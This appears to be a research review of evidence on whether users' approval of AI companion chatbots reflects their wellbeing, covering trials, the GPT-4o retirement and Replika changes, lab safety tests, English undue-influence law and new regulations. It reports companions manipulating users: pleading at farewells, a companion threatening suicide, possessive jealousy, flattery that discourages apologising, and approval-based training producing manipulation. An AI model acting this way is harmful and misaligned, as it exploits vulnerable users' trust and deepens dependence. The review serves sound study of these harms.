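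Some people want a controlling partner in fiction. Bhat found that a search for "boyfriend" on Character.AI brought up aggressive and possessive characters with tens of millions of conversations each. A user who asks for jealousy and rates it highly may mean only that the character was well written, much as a horror fan praises a frightening film. This doesn't apply to the woman whose companion threatened suicide, because she had not asked for that.

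### Incentives without intent

Coercive control usually involves someone who wants to dominate a partner. Often nobody at a companion-app company wants to dominate users, but commercial incentives may produce similar behavior without that intent. If pleading messages lengthen sessions, and a company keeps whatever lengthens sessions, its app may end up with the tactics of a possessive lover even if no employee thought of them. The experiments with simulated users showed that training on approval can produce manipulation in this way. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial incentives and training for engagement among the possible causes of jealous, needy companions, but presents these as hypotheses to test.

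The objection is that nearly every business wants to keep its customers, and that the behaviour may have a simpler source in the text that language models learn from, which includes many stories about jealous lovers. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was part of a search engine, insisted to a married journalist that he was in love with the chatbot and did not love his wife.

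The farewell audit gives mixed evidence on whether commercial incentives cause manipulative replies. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras, produced none, as the incentive theory would predict. But Chai, which had openly trained its chatbots to keep people talking, had the lowest rate of the other five. Incentives may better explain why such replies persist than how they began, since a company that tracks session length has little reason to remove replies that lengthen sessions.

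### What could a user be afraid of?

Losing the companion is the best-documented fear. About a third of the Reddit discussion that Lee and colleagues analysed was about changes to the underlying models and how to cope with them, and several interviewees said their companions had expressed fears of "disappearing". De Freitas cites a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and expected to mourn only a pet more. Just two of the 114 donated conversations showed distress about the bond itself, such as worry that the AI no longer cared.

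This fear probably biases what users say towards praise for the companion as it is and anger at any change, even one that would be good for them. It does not silence them. Users who lost GPT-4o complained loudly, because complaining was their best hope of getting it back.

There is moderate evidence, nearly all of it from interviews, that users fear being judged by other people. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees told their adult children that the AI was for business. Others preferred private forums because strangers mocked them on public ones. This fear would make people hide their affection for a chatbot from friends rather than exaggerate it in a rating. It could still affect approval indirectly, since five of the 13 interviewees valued the chatbot as a place free of judgement, and someone who confides only in a chatbot hears fewer outside opinions of it.

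Evidence that users fear exposure of what they have disclosed is the weakest. Nguyen and colleagues found people sharing their private lives in 35 of the 114 conversations, but did not measure whether users worried about a leak, or whether such worry made them reluctant to complain or delete an account. Donated chats are also a poor source of such evidence, because the people most afraid of exposure were probably among the 136 of 303 people in the original survey who did not agree to donate their conversations.

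## Trials and product changes that compare satisfaction with outcomes

Interviews and donated chats can show that someone loves a companion chatbot, but not whether they would be better off with a different one or none. Randomised trials come closer to showing this. Researchers assign people to chatbots at random, so the groups should differ only in which chatbot they use, and then measure separately how much people like it and how well they are doing. If approval were a good guide, the better-liked chatbot would also leave people better off.

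### Flattering advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people each imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, and participants read an AI reply that either agreed with the forum or took that person's side. In the other experiment, 800 people chatted for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives. Their chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

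The table shows how much flattery raised or lowered the average rating.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

People who received flattery rated the replies higher and were more eager to use the chatbot again, but were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, and called it objective or fair about as often as the other group did. If we count flattery as the worse treatment, a high rating was weak evidence that a person had received the worse treatment.

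The comparison chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to find fault, though, so some of the gap may come from people resenting it or feeling unusually contrite. It is also unclear whether they owed anyone an apology, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and nobody heard the other side. The imagined disputes avoid that problem, since the forum had given a verdict, but imagining an apology is easier than making one. Neither experiment measured whether anyone later made up with the other person.

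Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and reached the same conclusion. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, neither using a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling participants that an AI had written the reply removed the effect.

Flattery alone made approval an unreliable sign of good advice, even among people who had just started using the chatbot. A company that excluded dependent users' ratings would therefore still have this problem.

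### Liking fades while attachment grows

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap between liking and wanting among chatbot users.

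Researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They did this by adding a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, in different amounts. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a version and a topic, either personal matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

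In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. People never rated the warm versions as clearly more helpful. Yet they felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations with a warm version ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as they felt less understood. Most of this increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot.

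After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues detected no difference between the warm and cold groups in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with other people). A team that chose between versions on first-day ratings would have picked a warm one, and its users would have been no better or worse off than with a cold one. The ratings did not predict users' welfare, which is a milder problem than people preferring what harms them.

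The topic of conversation had a slightly larger effect. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics, although they had liked their conversations more at first. This difference is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between people.

Kirk and colleagues also classified each participant and found that 23 per cent grew sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less, which they called a signal of dependency. However, some people would fit that description by coincidence. Sadness rose in about 68 per cent of participants and liking fell in about 41 per cent, so if the two had been unrelated, about 28 per cent would have shown both.

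The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence that warmth contributes to the pattern. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the chatbot was warm and the conversations were personal, there was one more for every 11 people.

Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting because it does not show what people would do. The researchers therefore let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye if they chose. Of those who had talked to a chatbot for a month, 44 per cent said goodbye, and they reported much more sadness than those who did not. But the warm versions did not get more goodbyes overall, because the coldest one also got many.

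Moderate warmth produced both the highest engagement ratings and the strongest attachment, while people found the warmest version off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than that moderate level. A developer who adjusted a chatbot's warmth to maximize engagement ratings would therefore end up near the setting that made people most attached.

### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

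Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured dependence more directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three ways of talking (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the user's choice). Questionnaires covered loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

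On average, participants felt slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Treating time spent as approval would have made them look like the best-served users. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have used ChatGPT more because they had become lonelier. Most participants also did little more than the task required, and average use was 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

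The conditions that the researchers did assign had small and mixed effects. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those using either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of voice, because people talked to the voices for longer, and longer use was associated with worse outcomes. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own, so a chatbot that reduces dependence does not necessarily improve the rest of someone's life.

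Participants' favourable opinions of the chatbot were also linked to both good and bad outcomes. Those who saw it as a friend socialised less with other people and depended on it more. Those who trusted it more also depended on it more, but those who thought it cared about their troubles socialised more with other people. Fang and colleagues asked for these opinions only at the end of the study, so they cannot tell whether the opinions led to the outcomes or followed from them.

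### Can a chatbot relieve loneliness?

Some experiments have had more favourable results. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026) reviews studies in which a short session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. Moen writes for a company that has its own app, but also reports unfavourable findings. In a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults, people who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier, and lonelier people tended to use them more.

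Both findings could be correct. An hour of friendly conversation may make someone less lonely that evening without changing how many friends they have. If they praised the app that night, they would be right about how the evening went, but their praise would be poor evidence of the app's effect over a year.

Older people living alone may have more to gain. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study led by Valerie Jones of the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, who gave Amazon Echo voice assistants to 34 people over 50. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, and further among those whose device had a screen. One man video-called his niece while she was driving a combine harvester, and Jones recalls how his face lit up. The device helped him by putting him in touch with a relative, which a companion that only chats would not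 do.

SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and colleagues assigned nearly 300 first-year students to one of three activities for two weeks. Some texted another new student they did not know, some chatted every day with an AI companion that the researchers had designed to be as supportive as possible, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became measurably less lonely. The companion did no better than the journal, though it did not make anyone measurably lonelier.

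In the most recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased in-person social interaction. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after participants resumed using AI.

Among the participants, 84 per cent said they used AI mostly for productivity, so few were using it mainly for companionship. During the break, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. They may have been right to value ChatGPT for those tasks and still not have noticed that using it meant they talked less with colleagues.

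The effect was modest, and chance alone would produce one as large about 3 times in 100. Participants also knew which group they were in, and anyone who has given something up for two weeks has reason to feel that doing so was worthwhile. Still, this trial provides the comparison that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked, and its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who keep using an assistant must be better off in every respect.

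### Who benefits

Averages can hide large gains for some people and losses for others. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, the number of people in someone's life and compulsive use were better predictors. Curiosity and entertainment were the most common reasons for starting, and only 12 per cent started for companionship.

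Liu and colleagues sorted these users into seven types. Some users had gained social confidence and others risked becoming more isolated, even though their habits of use could be very similar. This is a reason not to assume that every frequent user is a victim. But the researchers used loneliness to help define the types, so differences in loneliness between them are unsurprising. A single survey also cannot show whether a confident user became confident because of the chatbot.

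Why people use an AI companion may matter more than how much they use it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chats. More intensive users reported higher wellbeing overall, but people who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot.

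*Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. The survey does not establish that confiding in a chatbot makes people worse off, although SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) interpreted it that way. Unhappy people have more to confide and may have fewer friends to confide in, so unhappiness could be what leads them to confide in a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that users with smaller social circles were more likely to seek companionship from the app.

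SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a later paper in the same journal, in which Zhang Qiyang and colleagues in Singapore argue that AI companions could deepen social inequality by putting the people who most need human support at the greatest risk. The Character.AI survey supports only part of that argument. People with small social circles tended to have lower wellbeing, but there was no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship strengthened or weakened this link.

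In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Many members reported less loneliness or better mental health, and few reported harm, though some said they were emotionally dependent. Many had not been looking for a partner but grew attached while using a chatbot for something else.

These accounts deserve weight because the members know their own lives and some describe real relief, but they are a poor guide to how often people benefit. The researchers could collect only the top-ranked posts, and a community that exists to support AI relationships is likely to reward happy stories. People whose relationships went badly may have left or never joined.

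### When a companion changes overnight

Companies sometimes withdraw a chatbot from all its users at once. This is a *natural experiment*, an event that researchers did not arrange and that affects people regardless of their own choices. It can reveal attachment that was not apparent during daily use.

In 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play and made its companions less romantic. Users had been more satisfied with their Replika than with their close friends, and only close family ranked higher, according to a survey cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026). After the change, many users described grief and betrayal, and some felt that their companion had died.

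When another companion app, Soulmate, closed down, users' reactions depended partly on what they thought their companion was. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, recounts a study in which some users tried to recreate the companion on another service. Others believed it could exist only in the original app and mourned it as dead. Losing the same product was therefore much harder for some users than for others.

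The largest case so far involved GPT-4o, whose flattery had caused an outcry in April 2025. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it as an option. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Beforehand, OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and that complaints about the August removal had helped shape the personality of newer models.

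The 0.1 per cent figure suggests that most people did not miss GPT-4o enough to keep selecting it. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the total included free users, who may not have had the option, and many people use whatever model appears first. Even 0.1 per cent of the 800 million weekly users mentioned earlier would be 800,000 people. The figure measures how many people preferred GPT-4o, but not how strongly they preferred it or whether it was good for them.

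Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts tagged #Keep4o from the nine days around GPT-4o's removal. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". About 13 per cent described practical dependence, such as creative work built around the model's usual behaviour, and 6 per cent expressed both. Well over half fitted none of Lai's categories.

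These percentages describe posts, and only 381 accounts wrote them. People who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, and those who used it may have exaggerated their feelings for an audience. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a far larger set of roughly 57,000 posts that it could classify by theme. About 15 per cent were mainly about users' experiences with GPT-4o, and about as many were about OpenAI's response and whether people could trust it.

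Some users were angry that they had no say. Lai found demands about users' rights in 28 per cent of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief. People can therefore protest loudly because a company acted high-handedly, whatever the value of what it removed. Other users had ordinary complaints about quality. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions, quotes one person who thought the new model reasoned badly and another who had cried all morning.

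### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said the newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman tested this by running 14 scripted conversations, five times each, with GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models. The users in the scripts were, for example, grieving, lonely or suicidal. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 (worst) to 10 (best).

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
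|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but the two changes in safety were. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting when someone was in danger. In one script, a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, and GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was also more likely to give advice better left to a professional. With a user who had panic attacks, it scored 7.6 for safe advice, compared with GPT-4o's 9.7.

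If these scores are right, the protesters were attached to a model that was worse at one kind of protection and better at another. Few of them could have known about the weakness, because a person in danger may find a conversation pleasantly calm when the chatbot fails to notice the danger.

Keeman and Keeman's results do not show that users imagined the coldness. The judge belongs to a company that the first author founded, and nobody has yet checked the judge's scores against those of human experts. Every model scored close to 9 for empathy, which leaves little room for differences to show. Keeman and Keeman did not test GPT-5.2, the model to which most ChatGPT use had moved by January 2026. The coldness users felt may have been a loss of flattery, playfulness or a familiar way of talking, none of which the judge scored separately.

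Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent and that people remembered its best moments. Its empathy scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, but o4-mini's varied even more, and nobody campaigned to save that model. Keeman and Keeman argue this is because few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which is plausible but untested.

### What grief can and cannot show

People grieve when they lose a good friend, and many also grieve when they leave an abusive partner. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of users with a valuable AI companion would grieve at losing it, as would 75 per cent of users who depended on a companion that did them no good. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.07, so an observer could infer almost nothing from a user's grief about which kind of companion they had lost.

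Users' grief when a product is withdrawn does show that their bond with it mattered and that breaking it hurts. That is a reason to give them notice and a chance to say goodbye, even if the company is right to withdraw the product. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting grew most near the end, so a survey taken a few weeks earlier would have underestimated it.

How former users fare afterwards would be more informative. If they were less lonely and saw more of their friends six months later than similar people who had kept their companions, dependence would become the likelier explanation. If they were worse off, the companion had probably been helping. The comparison group is essential because people also recover from losing someone who was good for them, so recovery alone would not be evidence of dependence. Lai studied posts from a nine-day period and Keeman and Keeman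 studied scripted conversations, so neither study shows how the people who lost GPT-4o are doing now.

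## Better measures than approval, and what the law requires

A company that wants better evidence than approval can ask people at a different time, ask different people, have someone else ask, or look at what happens to users instead. Each change deals with only some of the problems.

### Asking again after a break

People who depend on something may judge it differently once the craving has passed. To test this with Facebook, the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). The median answer was about $100. Among the 61 per cent who would deactivate for less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $102 to do so and compared them with the rest.

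The break freed about an hour a day. People spent some of it with friends and family and reported slightly better wellbeing (0.09 standard deviations), but they knew less about the news. About 80 per cent said the break had been good for them. Several weeks after it ended, they were using the Facebook app 22 per cent less than the comparison group. They also wanted up to 14 per cent less money to leave again.

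Their earlier habits and asking prices had therefore somewhat overstated what Facebook was worth to them. But the trial excluded everyone who wanted more than $102 to leave Facebook, and they may well have been the most dependent users. In a later trial by Allcott and colleagues with more than 35,000 people, leaving Facebook improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04.

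The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks shows that researchers can run the same experiment on chatbots. Timing the survey would be harder for a companion app, because a survey in the first few days would mostly measure grief, and nobody knows how long that lasts. A forced break could also be dangerous for somebody who confides in no one else, and a voluntary one would attract people who can easily do without the app.

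A cheaper method is to ask people how much they want to use a product in future. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let about 2,000 smartphone users set limits on their own later screen time. People with this option cut their use of the apps in the study by 16 per cent, and the researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of social media use. Return visits record only what users want in the moment, not how much they want to use the product in future. Knox and colleagues draw a similar distinction with the example of a smoker who wants to quit: a cigarette satisfies the smoker's present desire but not the wish to stop.

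### Why a price can mislead

Economists often measure a product's value by what people would pay to keep it or accept to give it up. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues found that this method is seriously flawed when quitting alone makes people worse off. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), they asked more than 1,000 American university students to put a price on quitting TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to quit TikTok on their own and $47 to quit Instagram. But they would have paid $28 and $10 respectively for everyone at their university, themselves included, to quit.

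Both answers can be sincere. Suppose a month with no TikTok on campus is worth $0 to a student, a month in which everybody uses it, including her, is worth −$28, and a month in which she alone stays off it is worth −$87. She would demand $59 to leave alone, the difference between −$28 and −$87, but she would also pay $28 to have TikTok removed from campus for everyone. A conventional survey would measure only the $59, which would suggest that TikTok was good for her.

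Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. The estimates are for students, who may suffer more than most people from missing what their friends are watching.

A companion app does not trap people in this way, since few users would feel left out of somebody else's private chats. But the price users would accept to give one up could still mislead, because it compares keeping the companion with losing it, and losing it may hurt badly. If a user would never have felt that pain without the app, the price counts a harm the app created as a benefit. Comparing users with similar people who never started would avoid this.

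### Former users and outside interviewers

Asking people who have left corrects for selection. In the invented example of 100 users, half of them dependent, ten people leave the good product and 40 leave the bad one, so a departure is four times as likely under bad treatment. Chen and Hiniker interviewed current and former partners of chatbots and asked what they would like to tell the companies. This method is slow and expensive, and former users may be bitter. It fails where dependence is so strong that nobody leaves.

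Users may hold back criticism out of fear or politeness, especially when a companion asks them to rate it. Confidential questions from an independent body reduce this problem, although the company has to share contact details or personal conversations. Researchers have tried this approach in care homes and chatbot trials. However, privacy does not weaken sincere attachment, as the interviews with British women showed.

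### Counting what changes in someone's life

Outcomes can show whether a companion harms people even when their attachment to it is sincere. Knox and colleagues define harm from a companion as leaving someone worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is important because an app that relieves loneliness a little may look good compared with no app, but still be worse than a version that doesn't plead with people to stay.

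Ifländer and colleagues count emotional harm whether or not the person recognises it. They also point out that some harms build up over months, so checking single replies may miss them. A team would have to follow people long enough to see whether they sleep, work and see their friends as much as before. Researchers in the nursing-home trial did something similar on a small scale by asking how often residents walked, rather than whether they were satisfied.

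Outcome studies are slow and need many participants. A trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, the size of Facebook's effect on emotional state. Large companies have enough users, so the greater obstacle is waiting months for a result when an A/B test of ratings takes days.

Somebody also has to decide which outcomes matter. A user might be less lonely but see fewer people, and could reasonably consider that an improvement. Asking users to name their goals before they start would leave more of that decision to them. It would not settle every case, because goals can also change for good reasons.

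### Changing how much each rating counts

If dependent users praise nearly everything, their complaints deserve more weight than their praise. Companies can train on complaints, as Chai Research did with low star ratings, though its aim was engagement, not welfare. But people also complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request or tells them they are wrong. Giving every complaint extra weight could therefore make sycophancy worse, and it would miss users the chatbot had convinced of something false. It would be safer for someone to read the complaints before deciding what they show.

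Limiting the heaviest users' influence would also help somewhat. Suppose 90 light users rate an app once each and 10 heavy users rate it 20 times each. The heavy users supply 200 of the 290 ratings, or 69 per cent. Counting each person once reduces their share of the average to 10 per cent, but it also gives less say to people who may need the product most, such as a disabled user who dictates every letter.

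A cap on the weight given to vulnerable users' conversations would do less during training, because it would weaken the reward for manipulating them but not remove it. None of the experiments with simulated users tried a cap.

Keeping users' ratings out of training removes that reward altogether, as long as the company doesn't then use approval to choose which version to ship. Meta did this in part for its AI characters, but still judged success by engagement. A team that ignores ratings in training also loses useful reports of wrong answers, unless it reviews the ratings separately.

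### What laboratories now measure

Laboratories have begun testing for behaviour that could make people dependent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the standard safety tests for future models would cover emotional reliance, including signs such as "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships". In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader judged that the updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's policy in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version.

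In one sample conversation, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model thanks them, says it wants to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks why talking to it feels easier. A reply like this should be tested for separately because it might earn fewer hearts than a declaration of love.

By August 2026, OpenAI was testing longer exchanges in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad replies and the conversation changes with each answer. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 for emotional reliance, down from 0.989 for the model it replaced. Non-compliant replies rose from 1.1 to 3.9 per cent in these deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI called the two models largely comparable on this test and said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in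 live experiments.

OpenAI sets the threshold for each reply in a written policy, which outside clinicians helped to review. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that AI models grade the replies. Clinicians who rated replies on mental health and reliance agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the boundary is fairly uncertain even among experts. OpenAI gives no pass mark for the August scores, and mainly compares each model with earlier ones. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concluded that a predicted rise in sexual content still met the company's "safety bar", but did not quantify that bar.

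The policy is stricter for teenagers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model not to engage in romantic role-play with users under 18 or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the under-18 reliance test.

These tests measure what the model writes, not how dependent users become. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI's mental-health tests check only whether a reply breaks policy, when the important question is whether it helps or harms the user. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test that partly addresses this complaint. More than 80 licensed experts helped build it, and it covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in October 2026, lists MentalHealthBench alongside the adversarial conversations.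 The test still scores replies, so it cannot show whether users are better off months later.

Outside groups have started their own tests. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1 per cent. They did well on emotional support and badly on helping people learn for themselves. A chatbot that comforts people without making them more capable could easily be popular. The rankings changed with the weight given to each behaviour, so no single score can establish which model treats people best.

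Using data and access from several laboratories, the research organisation Transluce tested 77 model variants on simulated users in crisis. It found large improvements in how models handled obvious emergencies. This is useful evidence about safety, but a chatbot can respond well to a suicidal user and still encourage a lonely user to rely on it.

### A burden of proof from English law

English courts have long dealt with agreements that people sign willingly because they trust someone who stands to gain. The doctrine of *undue influence* allows a court to cancel such an agreement. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided the leading case, Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2), in 2001. Most of the disputes in that case involved wives who had put up the family home as security for their husbands' business debts.

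Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment, explained how someone can prove undue influence without direct evidence of pressure:

1. She shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other party over her financial affairs. The law presumes influence in some relationships, such as solicitor and client, but not between husband and wife.
2. She shows that the transaction calls for explanation, because ordinary motives do not readily account for it. A birthday present needs no explanation, while giving away a house might.
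3. The other party must then produce evidence that she acted freely. Without it, the court will normally infer undue influence.

Independent advice is a common answer at the third step, but it is not always enough. Lord Nicholls pointed out that a person can fully understand a transaction and still enter it under someone else's influence. He also thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts would not ordinarily call for explanation, since couples often share their fortunes. Even so, he expected banks to take precautions whenever a wife gave such a guarantee. The usual precaution is written confirmation from a solicitor who has explained the risks to her face to face, without her husband present.

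A court applying the doctrine asks the party who benefits to explain a suspicious result, without assuming that the wife is incapable of judging for herself or that her husband is a bully. This makes the doctrine a promising model for assessing approval signals.

### What the same test would ask of a satisfaction metric

Etridge is about transactions, so applying its reasoning to ratings is an inference and not existing law. For ratings, the equivalent of the trust and confidence that Etridge discusses would be evidence that users rely heavily on the product or would find it painful to leave. A team could look for users who confide in nobody else or consult the chatbot before every personal decision, and do so before it sees the ratings.

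The second step would require a rise in approval that better service does not readily explain. Examples would include longer sessions after a chatbot pleads with a user not to leave, and the gain in retention that Slingshot AI predicted from rewarding agreement alone. Higher ratings for a translation tool that makes fewer mistakes would not meet this requirement. Without this step, companies would have to justify every popular improvement, which would be expensive and pointless.

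If both conditions held, the company could no longer offer the satisfaction metric as proof that the change was good for users. It would need other evidence, such as a trial that measured outcomes, users' opinions gathered after a break from the product, or an assessment by people who earn nothing from it. Until it had that evidence, it could keep the old version.

A pop-up suggesting that the user talk to a friend would be a poor substitute for independent advice, because it comes from the party that benefits. The solicitor in Etridge, by contrast, meets the wife alone and knows what she is signing. Even a good adviser would not fully solve the problem, for the reason Lord Nicholls gave.

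The comparison is limited because a court examines one transaction and can cancel it, while a metric combines millions of choices and nobody can give users back the time they spent. It also leaves open who would act as judge. A company's own release team has an interest in the answer, and a regulator would need access to internal experiments.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators have mostly regulated what companion apps must tell people, rather than how companies interpret their approval.

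| Law | Date | What it mainly regulates |
|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law, article 47 | In force 5 November 2025 | Disclosure and crisis response |
| California, SB 243 | In force 1 January 2026 | Disclosure and crisis response, with extra protection for children |
| California, laws on children's internet use | Signed 10 September 2026 | Use, through limits on children's chatbot sessions |
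| China, Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI | In force 15 July 2026 | Product design and safety, with dependence among the target harms |

New York requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

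California's SB 243 requires operators to make a similar disclosure wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and to publish a protocol on suicide. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be children to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which measures crises but not dependence. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

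Telling people they are talking to a machine does little to make their approval more reliable. Most people with an AI partner already know what it is. In the experiments on flattering advice, saying that an AI had written the reply did not remove the effect.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals (intermittent reinforcement), but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills in September 2026 that included limits on children's chatbot sessions. A time limit directly restricts heavy use, but it treats an hour of homework much like an hour of romantic role-play.

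China has addressed dependence most explicitly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's draft rules of December 2025 as aimed at addiction and other psychological harms. The draft would have required providers to assess how dependent users were and to intervene when they showed signs of addiction. It would also have required providers to offer an easy way to leave and barred them from obstructing users who tried to use it.

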